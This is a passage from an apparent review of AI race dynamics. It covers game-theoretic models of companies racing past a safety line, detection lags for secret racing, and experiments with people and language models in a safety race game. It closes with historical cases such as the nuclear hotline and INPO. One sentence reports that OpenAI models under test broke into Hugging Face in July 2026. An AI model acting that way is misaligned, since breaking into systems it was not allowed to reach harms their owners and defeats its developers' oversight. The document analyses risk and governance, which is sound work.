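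A large lead also makes pacing less attractive in the middle region. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the company behind always races, and the leader slows down and lets its rival catch up. With a hazard of 0.9, a leader on the safety line will slow down if its lead is less than about 0.29, which is the distance a racing company covers in 0.29 time units. With a longer lead, the leader prefers to race forever.

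This is consistent with Askell and colleagues' view that close rivals find restraint hardest. They were concerned about the temptation to rush while others hold back, whereas here a leader who is far ahead has more to lose by agreeing to a pause.

### What faster safety work changes

Both cutoffs are proportional to 1 − *g*, so they fall as safety work speeds up. If the hazard stays at 0.3 and *g* is 0.5, companies only race. If *g* rises to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and pacing becomes an equilibrium alongside racing. When *g* is 0.9, the cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.2, and universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety work lets a careful company advance almost as fast as a reckless one, so companies gain less by being reckless.

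But faster safety work also makes a race less dangerous, because the frontier pulls away from the line more slowly. This effect is absent when the hazard is constant, since any distance above the line is equally dangerous. It matters if the hazard starts from zero at the line and rises by *κ* for each unit of capability above it. With the same profit and discount figures and *g* at 0.5, racing and pacing are then both equilibria when *κ* is between about 2.9 and 7.5. As *g* approaches 1, this range moves down to between 2 and 4. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium for any *κ* below 4, even if safety work is almost as fast as development can be.

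Fudenberg and Koh prove that, in their model, faster safety work never makes pacing harder to sustain. It can make pacing possible, but companies in the middle region still need a reason to expect restraint from each other. Patience also favours pacing when the hazard rises with distance, because a patient company gives more weight to dangers that come late in the race.

### How the threat of racing supports restraint

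Companies can give each other a reason to keep pacing if each paces as long as both always have, and races forever once either stops. Under this rule, a company at hazard 0.9 gets a payoff of 0.40 by pacing and 0.345 by starting a race. The company gains nothing by racing first if its rival sees the change at once.

The threat to race is believable only because racing is an equilibrium. Once one company races, the other's best reply is to race too, so carrying out the threat is in its own interest. Fudenberg and Koh show that, when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, companies can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each values pacing at least as much as a joint race. At a hazard of 0.3, both companies prefer a joint race, so the threat of one can't keep them pacing.

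The rule is severe because one false alarm would start a race that the companies could not stop, with disaster after an average of 1.1 time units. In the model, nobody misreads a rival or breaks the rule by mistake. Real companies would do both, which is a good reason for the forgiveness that Askell and colleagues recommend. Fudenberg and Koh's other pacing strategy is gentler: it depends only on where the companies stand now, and lets them return to pacing after a small departure.

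But mutual restraint is not always safe. Fudenberg and Koh find that two companies can sometimes both earn more by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits, than by pacing, if they are patient enough relative to the gains from progress. Each tolerates the other's turn because it wants its own. This exposes everyone to a danger that pacing would avoid, so a regulator who saw rivals cooperating would still have to check whether they were pacing or taking turns to race.

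### When a rival can race in secret

So far, each company could always see its rival's capability. In reality, AI companies keep their strongest models to themselves for a while. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suppose that a company deploys each model after a fixed delay *L*, and that its rival sees the model only then. This delay is the detection lag, the time between a breach and its discovery. Profit and danger also begin only at deployment.

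A company that secretly races for the whole lag builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. Its rival then discovers the breach and races too, but can't close the gap. With a constant hazard, cheating is worth

$$B(L)=\frac{1-e^{-aL}}{a}+\frac{e^{-aL}}{b}$$

where *a* = *r* − *α* + *βg* + *λ* and *b* = *r* − *α* + *β* + *λ*. The first term covers the period when the rival is still pacing, and the second covers the open race that follows. With a hazard of 0.9, *a* is 2.4 and *b* is 2.9. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, 0.382 with a lag of 0.3, and 0.410 with a lag of 1. Pacing is worth 0.40 throughout. The two are equal at a lag of about 0.61, so pacing holds only if rivals discover a breach within that time.

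These values, and the ones in the table, are calculations from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas and not results they report.

| Hazard rate | Value of an open race | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | 0.333 or less | Any |

The time units have no fixed length, so 0.61 can't be converted into months, but it is a little over half the average time to disaster in an open race at that hazard. With a lag of 0.61, the cheat's profits would also be about 36 percent higher throughout the race than if both companies had started racing together.

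The greater companies believe the danger is, the slower their detection can be while still sustaining pacing. Companies that put the hazard at 0.6 need to detect a breach about seven times as fast as companies that put it at 0.9. In the last row, pacing can survive any lag because a company wouldn't want to race above the line even if its rival never found out. But once there is a lag, joint racing also remains possible at every hazard. If two companies are level and one is certain to race, the other can't make the frontier any safer by slowing down.

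The assumption that danger starts at deployment is doubtful. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested. If secret models are dangerous from the start, cheating is less attractive than the table implies, because the side that cheats takes on risk before it gains anything. The other side is also in more danger than it knows.

For governments, the time available to respond to cheating may shrink while an agreement is in force. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the halted leader, because about four-fifths of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme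 that starts later would move faster. One started in month 24 would need only 5.7 months.

The agreement can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country no more than it gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, this requires countries to have at least 6.9 months to respond to cheating, and after 18.9 months of the pause they have less than that. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement not worth making. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months and require about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and an invented scenario. The more robust conclusion is that a pause on AI development becomes harder to police every month if it doesn't also limit computing power.

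### Why companies race

Fudenberg and Koh's model shows when companies will slow down but does not separate their reasons for racing. Gan separates those reasons in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the model of three companies in which a race takes 18 months, or 69 under a common rule.

Gan asks how much danger a month's delay must remove before a company accepts it. Under a common rule chosen for the companies' joint benefit, the answer is a hazard reduction of 0.25 percentage points, which only compensates for receiving the profits a month later. For a racing company, it is about 8.3 points, or 33 times as much. With *N* companies, the requirement has three parts:

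| Reason to go faster | Formula | Percentage points per month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting: profits arrive sooner | *r* | 0.25 |
| Harm to others: the company counts only its share of the danger | (*N* − 1)*r* | 0.50 |
| Contest: a head start improves its chance of the prize | *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* | 7.5 |

In this model, *r* is 0.25 percent a month and *π*, the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain, is one half. *κ* now measures how much a head start matters instead of describing a hazard. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

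The contest looks overwhelmingly important here, but the reasons reinforce each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger it causes needs three times as much inducement to give up any private gain, including a better chance of the prize. Removing one reason at a time has these effects:

| Conditions | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
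| Full race | 50% | 75% |
| Contest kept, each company counts all the danger from its own research | 3.1% | 33% |
| Contest removed, each counts only its share | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing either one slows the companies drastically. The 6 percent in the last row applies if companies keep devoting 5 percent of their computing power to safety. It falls to 4.1 percent if they all devote 25 percent. Much of the benefit also depends on a very long delay. If the common rule may delay the companies by no more than 12 months, the lowest chance of catastrophe it can achieve is 47 percent.

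Gan assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, then sets the strength of the contest at whatever level explains this, so the 7.5 points don't measure how badly companies want to win. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a racing company needs that chance to fall by only 1.7 points to accept a month's delay, and the contest accounts for about 1 point of that. If the chance is below about 12 percent, discounting and harm to others more than explain the assumed speed without any contest. A company that thinks the danger is small may therefore race hard without caring much about beating its rivals.

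In this model, if companies immediately published every capability finding in full, the contest would end because nobody could get ahead. The harm to others would also disappear, because each company would feel the whole effect of its research on the common danger. Gan notes that actual open releases fall short of this because they come late, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals.

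Gan is more pessimistic than Fudenberg and Koh about voluntary restraint. If one of the three companies in Gan's model slows to the coordinated pace alone, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of what a rule for everyone would achieve. A joint pledge would fail too, since each company would gain by breaking it. The two papers disagree mainly because Gan's companies choose a research share once and keep it, so nobody can punish a breach, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies can react. Whether a voluntary agreement can work therefore depends heavily on whether rivals can see what the others are doing soon enough to respond.

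### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider two companies that can stop developing AI but can never restart. In their model, danger comes from developing new capability and ends when both have stopped, while profits from existing systems continue. The model suits a disaster that strikes when AI crosses some unknown threshold, but not one that systems already in use could cause at any time.

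Competition does limited harm if each company can immediately see when the other stops. At some point, the danger of continuing outweighs the growth in profit, even for a company whose rival has already stopped. A company that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes further. In one example, where better AI lowers production costs, a company whose rival never started stops after 0.511 time units, while two competing companies stop no later than 0.588.

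Delay changes this. Suppose that news of a stop takes a random time to reach the rival. With *r* = 0.1, *λ* = 1, *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.25, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

$$\frac{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}{r\alpha}=15$$

time units. With faster news, every equilibrium has both companies stopping eventually. The average time to disaster in this example is 1 time unit, so at the threshold the rival has only a one-in-sixteen chance of hearing in time. Stopping first is still worth the gamble because joint survival is worth 10 to each company and racing on is worth about 1.2.

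This delay is far longer than the 0.61 in the earlier example because *Racing to Ruin* assumes that the companies are much more patient and that stopping removes the danger completely. Here the delay holds up a rival's reply to an honest stop, whereas in the earlier example it hid a breach. Neither number is a guide to how fast inspectors must work. In both models, slower detection makes a race easier to sustain, as long as each company knows that the other responds to incentives.

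It may not know this. If each company thinks its rival might be of a type that never stops, the outcome depends on trust as well as on speed of detection. With an average delay of 2 time units and the other figures unchanged, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these results:

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both always race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Stopping together and racing are both equilibria |
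| Above about 17% | Stopping first can pay, and an endless race between two willing companies becomes unlikely |

The required trust is low because survival is worth much more than racing. Below the first threshold, two companies race to disaster even though both would be willing to stop, because neither trusts the other to do so.

When trust is low, faster detection can make it harder for rivals to stop. Suppose two companies plan to stop on the same date. Each is tempted to carry on until it confirms that the other has stopped. When news is slow, waiting for it is dangerous, so they keep to the date, but faster news makes waiting less risky and the plan fails. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, each company thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. Two willing companies can stop together if the news takes longer than 2.3 time units to arrive on average. Between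 2.3 and 0.56, they can't stop at all. Below 0.56, the news arrives fast enough for one of them to risk stopping first.

This is a real but narrow objection to the idea that any improvement in monitoring helps. In the example, it applies only to companies that put the chance between roughly 7 and 12 percent. Parties to a signed agreement would presumably trust each other more than that.

The results also change if danger remains after both companies stop. Each company's choice then depends on how much the danger would grow if it continued, not on how large the danger already is. A company that already faces a high risk has less future profit to protect, so it may race harder. Governments that hope a frightening level of danger will persuade rivals to negotiate may therefore be disappointed, particularly if stopping would do little to reduce the danger.

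### Where the assumptions are weakest

Real AI companies have more than one rival. In Gan's model, two companies put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research and run a 53 percent risk of catastrophe. With three companies, the figures are 50 and 75 percent, and with four, 95 and 81 percent. The argument that companies stop when they can see each other stop extends to larger groups, but each member has to be visible to the others. Whether the agreement holds may then depend on the slowest detection in the group.

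The models also don't account for newcomers. An entrant could start from an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier and would have little existing profit to lose. If the established companies pace, they give it time to catch up. It might then join them, as the trailing company does in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, but only if it sees the same danger and can expect the same rewards. Restraint among today's leaders would probably require some control over entry, which a cartel would also want.

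The assumption of equal loss matters even more. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 but one company expects half of all disasters to leave it unharmed. It then faces a hazard of only 0.45, which is below the lower cutoff of 0.5. Racing is worth 0.408 to it and pacing is worth 0.40, so it races. Its rival can't prevent this by threatening to race too. But a company that cares about harm to the public, or expects to pay for it, has more reason to pace than it does in the model.

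Safety progress also probably depends on what the companies do. A company that slows capability research can move computing power into safety, which would raise *g* and make pacing more attractive. But if safety researchers need the strongest models to work with, slowing capability research would slow safety progress too. Gan finds that when all three racing companies raise their safety spending from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, they also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls only from 75 to 54 percent. The companies speed up because safety work makes speed less dangerous.

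Finally, Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies always know where the safety line is, but nobody can yet measure it for real AI systems. If one company thinks the line is further ahead than its rival does, it can believe it is pacing while the rival sees a breach and starts to race. Companies that want to pace together must therefore agree on a test of what is safe before they agree on a speed.

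## What people and language models do in experimental races

Models of AI races assume that companies weigh the danger of rushing against the gain. Researchers can't rerun the real race to check this, so they have tested it on volunteers and language models in short games played for small sums or points.

### A race reduced to a game

The best-studied game descends from an evolutionary model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Players in such a model follow fixed strategies and tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than calculating their best move. Teams that skip safety work move *s* times as fast as careful ones but lose everything with probability *p*. In a short race for a large prize, everyone would do better if all were careful once *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, but recklessness still spreads unless *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If reckless teams are 1.5 times as fast,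 the population ends up reckless and worse off when *p* is between 33 and 78 percent. With five teams, the upper limit rises to 94 percent, because a larger group is more likely to contain a reckless team, which then wins.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a version of this race. Each player runs a company and chooses Safe or Unsafe development in every round, without knowing what the other is choosing. Safe moves the company 1 step and Unsafe moves it 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race ends with probability 0.2 after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and a tie splits the prize. Players also earn 1 unit each in every round where both choose Safe, and 2 each where both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the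 Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player earns 0.6.

Choosing Unsafe more often raises a player's risk of a setback, in which the player loses everything earned in the race. The risk equals the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A player who chooses Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 percent cap runs a 30 percent risk. Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback.

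Two players who always play Safe expect 59 units each. Two who always play Unsafe expect about 61 each under the lowest cap, 27 under the middle one and 7 under the highest, so they do slightly better than the Safe pair under the lowest cap and much worse under the other two. But mutual care is fragile, because one Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe. In a nine-round race, that move carries a setback risk of only 10 percent even under the highest cap, and it lets the player win the whole prize instead of half.

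### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, after others had timed out, failed a comprehension test or dropped out. About 44 percent of the 338 were South African. Each participant received £2 and could earn up to £5 more.

The evolutionary model for this game predicts a sharp drop in Unsafe play between the middle and highest caps. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), who later gave the game to language models, report its predictions as 99 percent Unsafe play under the 10 percent cap, 98 percent under the 60 percent cap and 2 percent under the 90 percent cap. People chose Unsafe 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time under the same caps. Unsafe was the better strategy only under the two lower caps, where people chose it less often than predicted. They chose it far more often than predicted under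 the highest cap.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses. They expected players to be more cautious under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap, and a player's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis. They added the 10 percent cap later, and the difference of about 8 points between it and the other caps is only just statistically significant.

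The other patterns in the data are exploratory findings that a new experiment would need to confirm. The clearest is that players copied their opponents. The odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later, but this effect was smaller and only marginally significant once the analysis accounted for what happened in between.

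The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (*p* = 0.048). This result is no longer statistically significant if the regression leaves out the first-round choice. After choosing Unsafe, a player was estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. A simpler regression that doesn't separate these cases shows no clear effect of position.

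The evidence for copying is stronger, but it isn't secure either. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a type of regression that allows for some pairs being more reckless throughout. In that regression, the estimated effect is less than half as large and just misses significance (*p* = 0.057). They also warn that each choice depends on the whole history of the race, so the estimates don't isolate the effect of one Unsafe move. Still, experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually find copying, and one would also expect it in a stag hunt.

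### How language models played

Pham and colleagues ran the same two-player race with seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 54 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Three of Google's Gemini models chose Unsafe between 73 and 83 percent of the time. People chose it 56 percent of the time.

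The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The table shows the share of Unsafe choices over whole races, but the figures for people exclude the first round.

| Setback cap | Evolutionary model | People | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% | 12% | 58% | 100% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% | 15% | 50% | 72% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% | 15% | 57% | 54% |

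None of these three language models follows the predicted pattern. Claude Opus 5 comes closest, since it chose Unsafe almost always under the lowest cap and almost never under the highest. But its overall Unsafe rate of 33 percent implies that it also chose Safe under the middle cap, where the evolutionary model predicts that nearly all players choose Unsafe.

Having almost the same average as people doesn't make GPT-5.4-nano a good stand-in for them, because people varied widely. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, people's races fell into all eleven, whereas every Claude Opus 5 race fell into just two. The opponent's last move best predicted the next choice for people and Claude Sonnet 5, while the gap between the two companies best predicted it for GPT-5-nano.

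Small changes to the prompt could affect how models played more than any other factor. Pham and colleagues added a sentence describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Changing the description from most cautious to boldest raised the rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played.

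It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that is not among the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those about how a round changes the state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. A model that can state the rules may therefore be choosing without understanding the consequences. Such simulations can help researchers find flaws in a game before they pay people to play it, but they are poor evidence of what a company or government would do.

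### When everyone loses together

The main limitation of this race game, for both people and language models, is that a setback hurts only the winner who played Unsafe, not the loser. A player can therefore sometimes do better by losing. Under the 90 percent cap, a player who faces an always-Unsafe rival can choose Safe once and Unsafe from then on. The player then stays half a step behind and earns about 17 units on average with no risk, compared with 7 for staying level with the rival. Losing would no longer be safe if the winner's setback also hit the loser.

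Han and colleagues added a shared disaster to their evolutionary model by making the careful team lose some or all of its earnings when its reckless rival has a disaster. The thresholds stay the same in short races, but recklessness becomes more common in long races because being careful no longer protects a team. Kunreuther and Heal's baggage model similarly implies that sharing a danger more fully does not by itself make anyone more careful.

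Experiments on climate change provide better evidence about shared danger. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes a game that students played in groups of six. Each student had €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, everyone lost their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent.

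| Chance of losing everything | Average kept by paying a fair share and succeeding | Average kept if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Here groups were much more likely to reach the target when the danger was greater, as self-interest would suggest. But half the groups still fell short when failure was almost certain to ruin them. Most of those groups came close, which suggests that they wanted to succeed but each member relied a little too much on the others.

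Milinski and colleagues told every group exactly how much it needed to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg made that amount uncertain in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). In their game, each of ten players could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each player. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15.

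When the players know the threshold, they are in a stag hunt. If the threshold is 150 chips and the group is on course to meet it exactly, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves less than €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could instead be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, with equal probability, each extra chip above 100 reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 payment, the chip brings its contributor €0.20 but costs €1. It brings the group €2, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

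People behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the catastrophe, even if they were unsure how large the loss would be. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. Under a known threshold, players contributed close to what they had proposed and pledged, but under an uncertain one they pledged less than they had proposed and contributed less than they had pledged.

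Players can have reason to contribute even when some uncertainty remains. With the payoffs above, contributing an expensive chip becomes worthwhile for the individual once the possible range is no more than 15 chips wide, because each chip then removes at least a fifteenth of the danger. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the prediction that there is such a dividing line and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. Reducing uncertainty modestly could therefore make cooperation possible or achieve nothing, depending on how much uncertainty there was at the start.

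For AI, the threshold corresponds to the safety line in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which nobody can yet measure. Rivals could instead agree on a definite limit, such as a capability that none of them will exceed until they have certain safeguards. But crossing an agreed limit doesn't trigger disaster as crossing a known threshold would, so restoring the stag hunt also requires a penalty. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, a contributor loses €0.80 on each expensive chip, so a fine slightly above that for every missing chip would be enough.

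### Role-playing games

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game that gives up experimental control for realism. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies as they develop AI over several simulated years, and they can negotiate, spy, sign treaties and attack each other. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games held between 2020 and 2024. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and teams commonly broke the agreements they made. No team chose to delay deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators offered this choice in almost every game. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked to stop the leader.

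These results are suggestive, particularly because many players worked on AI or were training to, and knew the arguments for caution. But the results come from the recollections of three facilitators who had also designed the game and filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The rules probably also encouraged cheating. After teams agreed to a treaty, the facilitator could ask each one in secret whether it would comply, and a team that cheated near the end of the game had little time left to face the consequences.

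### Applying the results to companies and states

Rivals in experiments respond to what they see each other do, and this is the finding most likely to apply to real races. It appears in the race experiment and in many earlier ones, and it doesn't depend on the size of the stakes. If companies behave the same way, one visible breach of a safety agreement could lead rivals to breach it too, and they could also copy visible restraint. An agreement should therefore make it easy to tell a breach from a misunderstanding before anyone retaliates.

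The effect of threshold uncertainty should also carry over to states and companies, since it follows from the incentives rather than from students' habits. It may be weaker between companies that deal with each other for years, because they can respond to a breach later, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's players contributed only once.

The percentages from these experiments don't predict how companies or states would behave. A volunteer who risks a few pounds has no shareholders or voters to answer to, and no staff who might resign over safety. The volunteers in the race also knew the exact risk of each choice, while AI companies disagree about whether the danger exists. Real decision-makers might take more care when millions of lives are at stake, or they might convince themselves that the risk is small.

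It isn't clear whether the experiments make cooperation look too hard or too easy. Players couldn't talk, sign a contract or ask a regulator to impose a rule on both of them, all of which companies can do. But each player saw the rival's last move and exact position after every round. No AI company knows that much about its competitors, so one could cut corners on safety for months before its rivals could copy it.

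None of these laboratory experiments combines the main features of the AI race: a large prize for coming first, a disaster that strikes every competitor, and a danger threshold that nobody can locate. The race game has the prize, and the climate games have the shared disaster. Adding a shared setback to the race game would be cheap, and would show whether people become more careful or try harder to win when losing no longer protects them from the setback.

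## How earlier rivals protected each other

Unlike players in laboratory games, governments and companies can sign agreements, send in inspectors or appeal to a regulator. They used such measures in five earlier cases where one party's accident threatened its rivals. Three cases concern nuclear weapons, and two concern industries that had lost the public's trust after a disaster.

### The hotline and the 1971 accidents agreement

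During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev bargained through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some of their messages took many hours to arrive. At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what the Soviets wanted. Neither government wanted a nuclear war, but either might have started one by misreading the other.

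A 1958 proposal for a direct link between Washington and Moscow failed. After the Cuban missile crisis, the two governments took only six months to go from an American proposal to a signed agreement, their first on arms control (Miller, *Nuclear Hotlines*, 2020). The link, a pair of teletype machines, opened in August 1963 and did not require either side to reveal anything about its weapons. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement a limited but practical step.

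In the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to report immediately any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each also agreed to report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems if they could create such a risk, and to give notice of planned missile launches beyond its own territory in the other's direction. Urgent messages were to go through the hotline.

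The agreement has no inspection clause, and each side promises to improve its own safeguards only "as it deems necessary". It can work without inspectors because states must report mainly those events that would be dangerous for them to hide. For example, a state that launches a test missile towards its rival without warning risks a nuclear response. The agreement doesn't require states to report minor accidents deep inside their own territory, which they could hide without that risk.

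The hotline's record is mixed. Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty messages on it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967 while trying to arrange a ceasefire. Miller notes that the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, also used it to complain that President Johnson's assurances about Israel were untrue and to threaten military action. Johnson responded by moving a fleet towards the Syrian coast. In 1971, Henry Kissinger sent a hotline message to keep pressure on Moscow during the war between India and Pakistan. President Obama used the line in 2016 to warn Russia against hacking the US election, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*.

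A hotline makes communication faster without making it friendlier. Miller regards it as an insurance policy, which seems right. Nobody can show that the Washington-Moscow hotline prevented a war, but it cost little and gave away no secrets. Both governments kept it through every change in their relations, replacing the teletype with satellite links, fax and then email.

### Sharing the locks on nuclear weapons

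A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. American officials had good reason to want Soviet weapons locked too, since a rogue Soviet officer could fire a missile at the United States. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that the United States shared basic designs for the locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both governments saw the benefit, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

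The United States couldn't inspect Soviet weapons to see whether they had locks, but it hardly needed to, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to fear a rogue officer.

The argument against sharing nuclear weapon locks became stronger as the locks improved. Engineers built later versions deep into the weapon, so explaining them fully would have revealed part of the weapon's design. A rival that trusts its locks may also feel freer to disperse its weapons or keep them ready to fire. In the 1990s the United States decided against sharing the technology with China.

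RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies this history to AI. The United States may again want to make a competitor safer to protect itself, but doing so could help China build more capable AI. RAND therefore thinks it may be safer to avoid technical matters and work on risk management protocols or incident reporting. It also concludes from the case of the locks that cooperation may depend on experts having already dealt with each other for years, which is a reason to start talks before there is anything to agree on.

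### Securing Soviet weapons after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its strategic nuclear weapons ended up in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. American officials began to worry less about a deliberate attack than about unpaid guards, badly kept storage sites and weapons scientists in need of work. A thief could sell a warhead to Russia's enemies as easily as to America's, so both countries had reason to fear a theft.

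Late that year, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its own budget on the problem. The Nunn-Lugar programme paid for dismantling missiles, submarines and bombers, guarding nuclear material, and employing former weapons scientists on civilian projects. In return, Russia let Americans into some of its most sensitive sites. But it kept its warhead designs secret, and Russian staff took the warheads apart with no Americans present. American officials could audit Russia's use of the equipment they supplied and count the missiles and submarines that contractors cut up.

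Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had given up all their warheads by the end of 1996, and by 2013 the programme had helped to deactivate more than 7,000. Russia then let the main agreement lapse because it could now pay for its own security and disliked giving Americans access and protecting their contractors from liability. A narrower agreement kept some of the work going until relations broke down over Ukraine. At the end of 2014, Russia told the United States it would refuse most of the remaining help with guarding nuclear material.

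Theft was still a danger to both countries in 2014, so a shared danger was not enough to keep them working together. Nunn-Lugar is also less relevant to AI than it first appears, because Russia accepted the help when it was nearly bankrupt and hardly competing with the United States, and withdrew as the rivalry returned. Similarly, the United States and China opened a joint nuclear security training centre outside Beijing in 2016, but competition between them has since derailed official contact on the subject, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that runs unofficial talks between their experts.

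### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, many utility executives had until then regarded nuclear plants as much like fossil-fuel plants, so they watched the output and left others to run the plants. A presidential commission on the accident warned that following government rules does not guarantee safety, and told the industry to set and police its own standards. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

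Nuclear plant operators had a strong common interest in preventing another meltdown, because one anywhere in the country could turn the public against every plant, including the well-run ones. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his history of the industry's transformation, *Hostages of Each Other*, after this predicament. The operators also hoped that policing themselves would spare them stricter regulation.

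Reactor operators also depended on each other financially, because the Price-Anderson Act requires all of them to contribute to compensation after an accident at any of their plants. Synapse Energy Economics' *Financial Insecurity* reports that the coverage required for each accident later rose from $560 million to $9.3 billion. Most of this money consists of premiums that fall due only after an accident, according to a statement in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 107-666*. With roughly a hundred reactors in the country, even a careful operator could owe nearly $90 million for each of its reactors after an accident at another company's plant.

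INPO sends inspectors, including staff on loan from other companies' plants, to examine each plant and the head office behind it, and then grades the plant. It also analyses mishaps, circulates the lessons and accredits training. According to Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), which relies heavily on Rees, INPO uses the grades to identify the best and worst performers to the top executives of all the companies at an annual meeting. The report calls this "management by embarrassment". If a plant's managers resist, INPO can appeal directly to the chief executive. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, it got the managers replaced.

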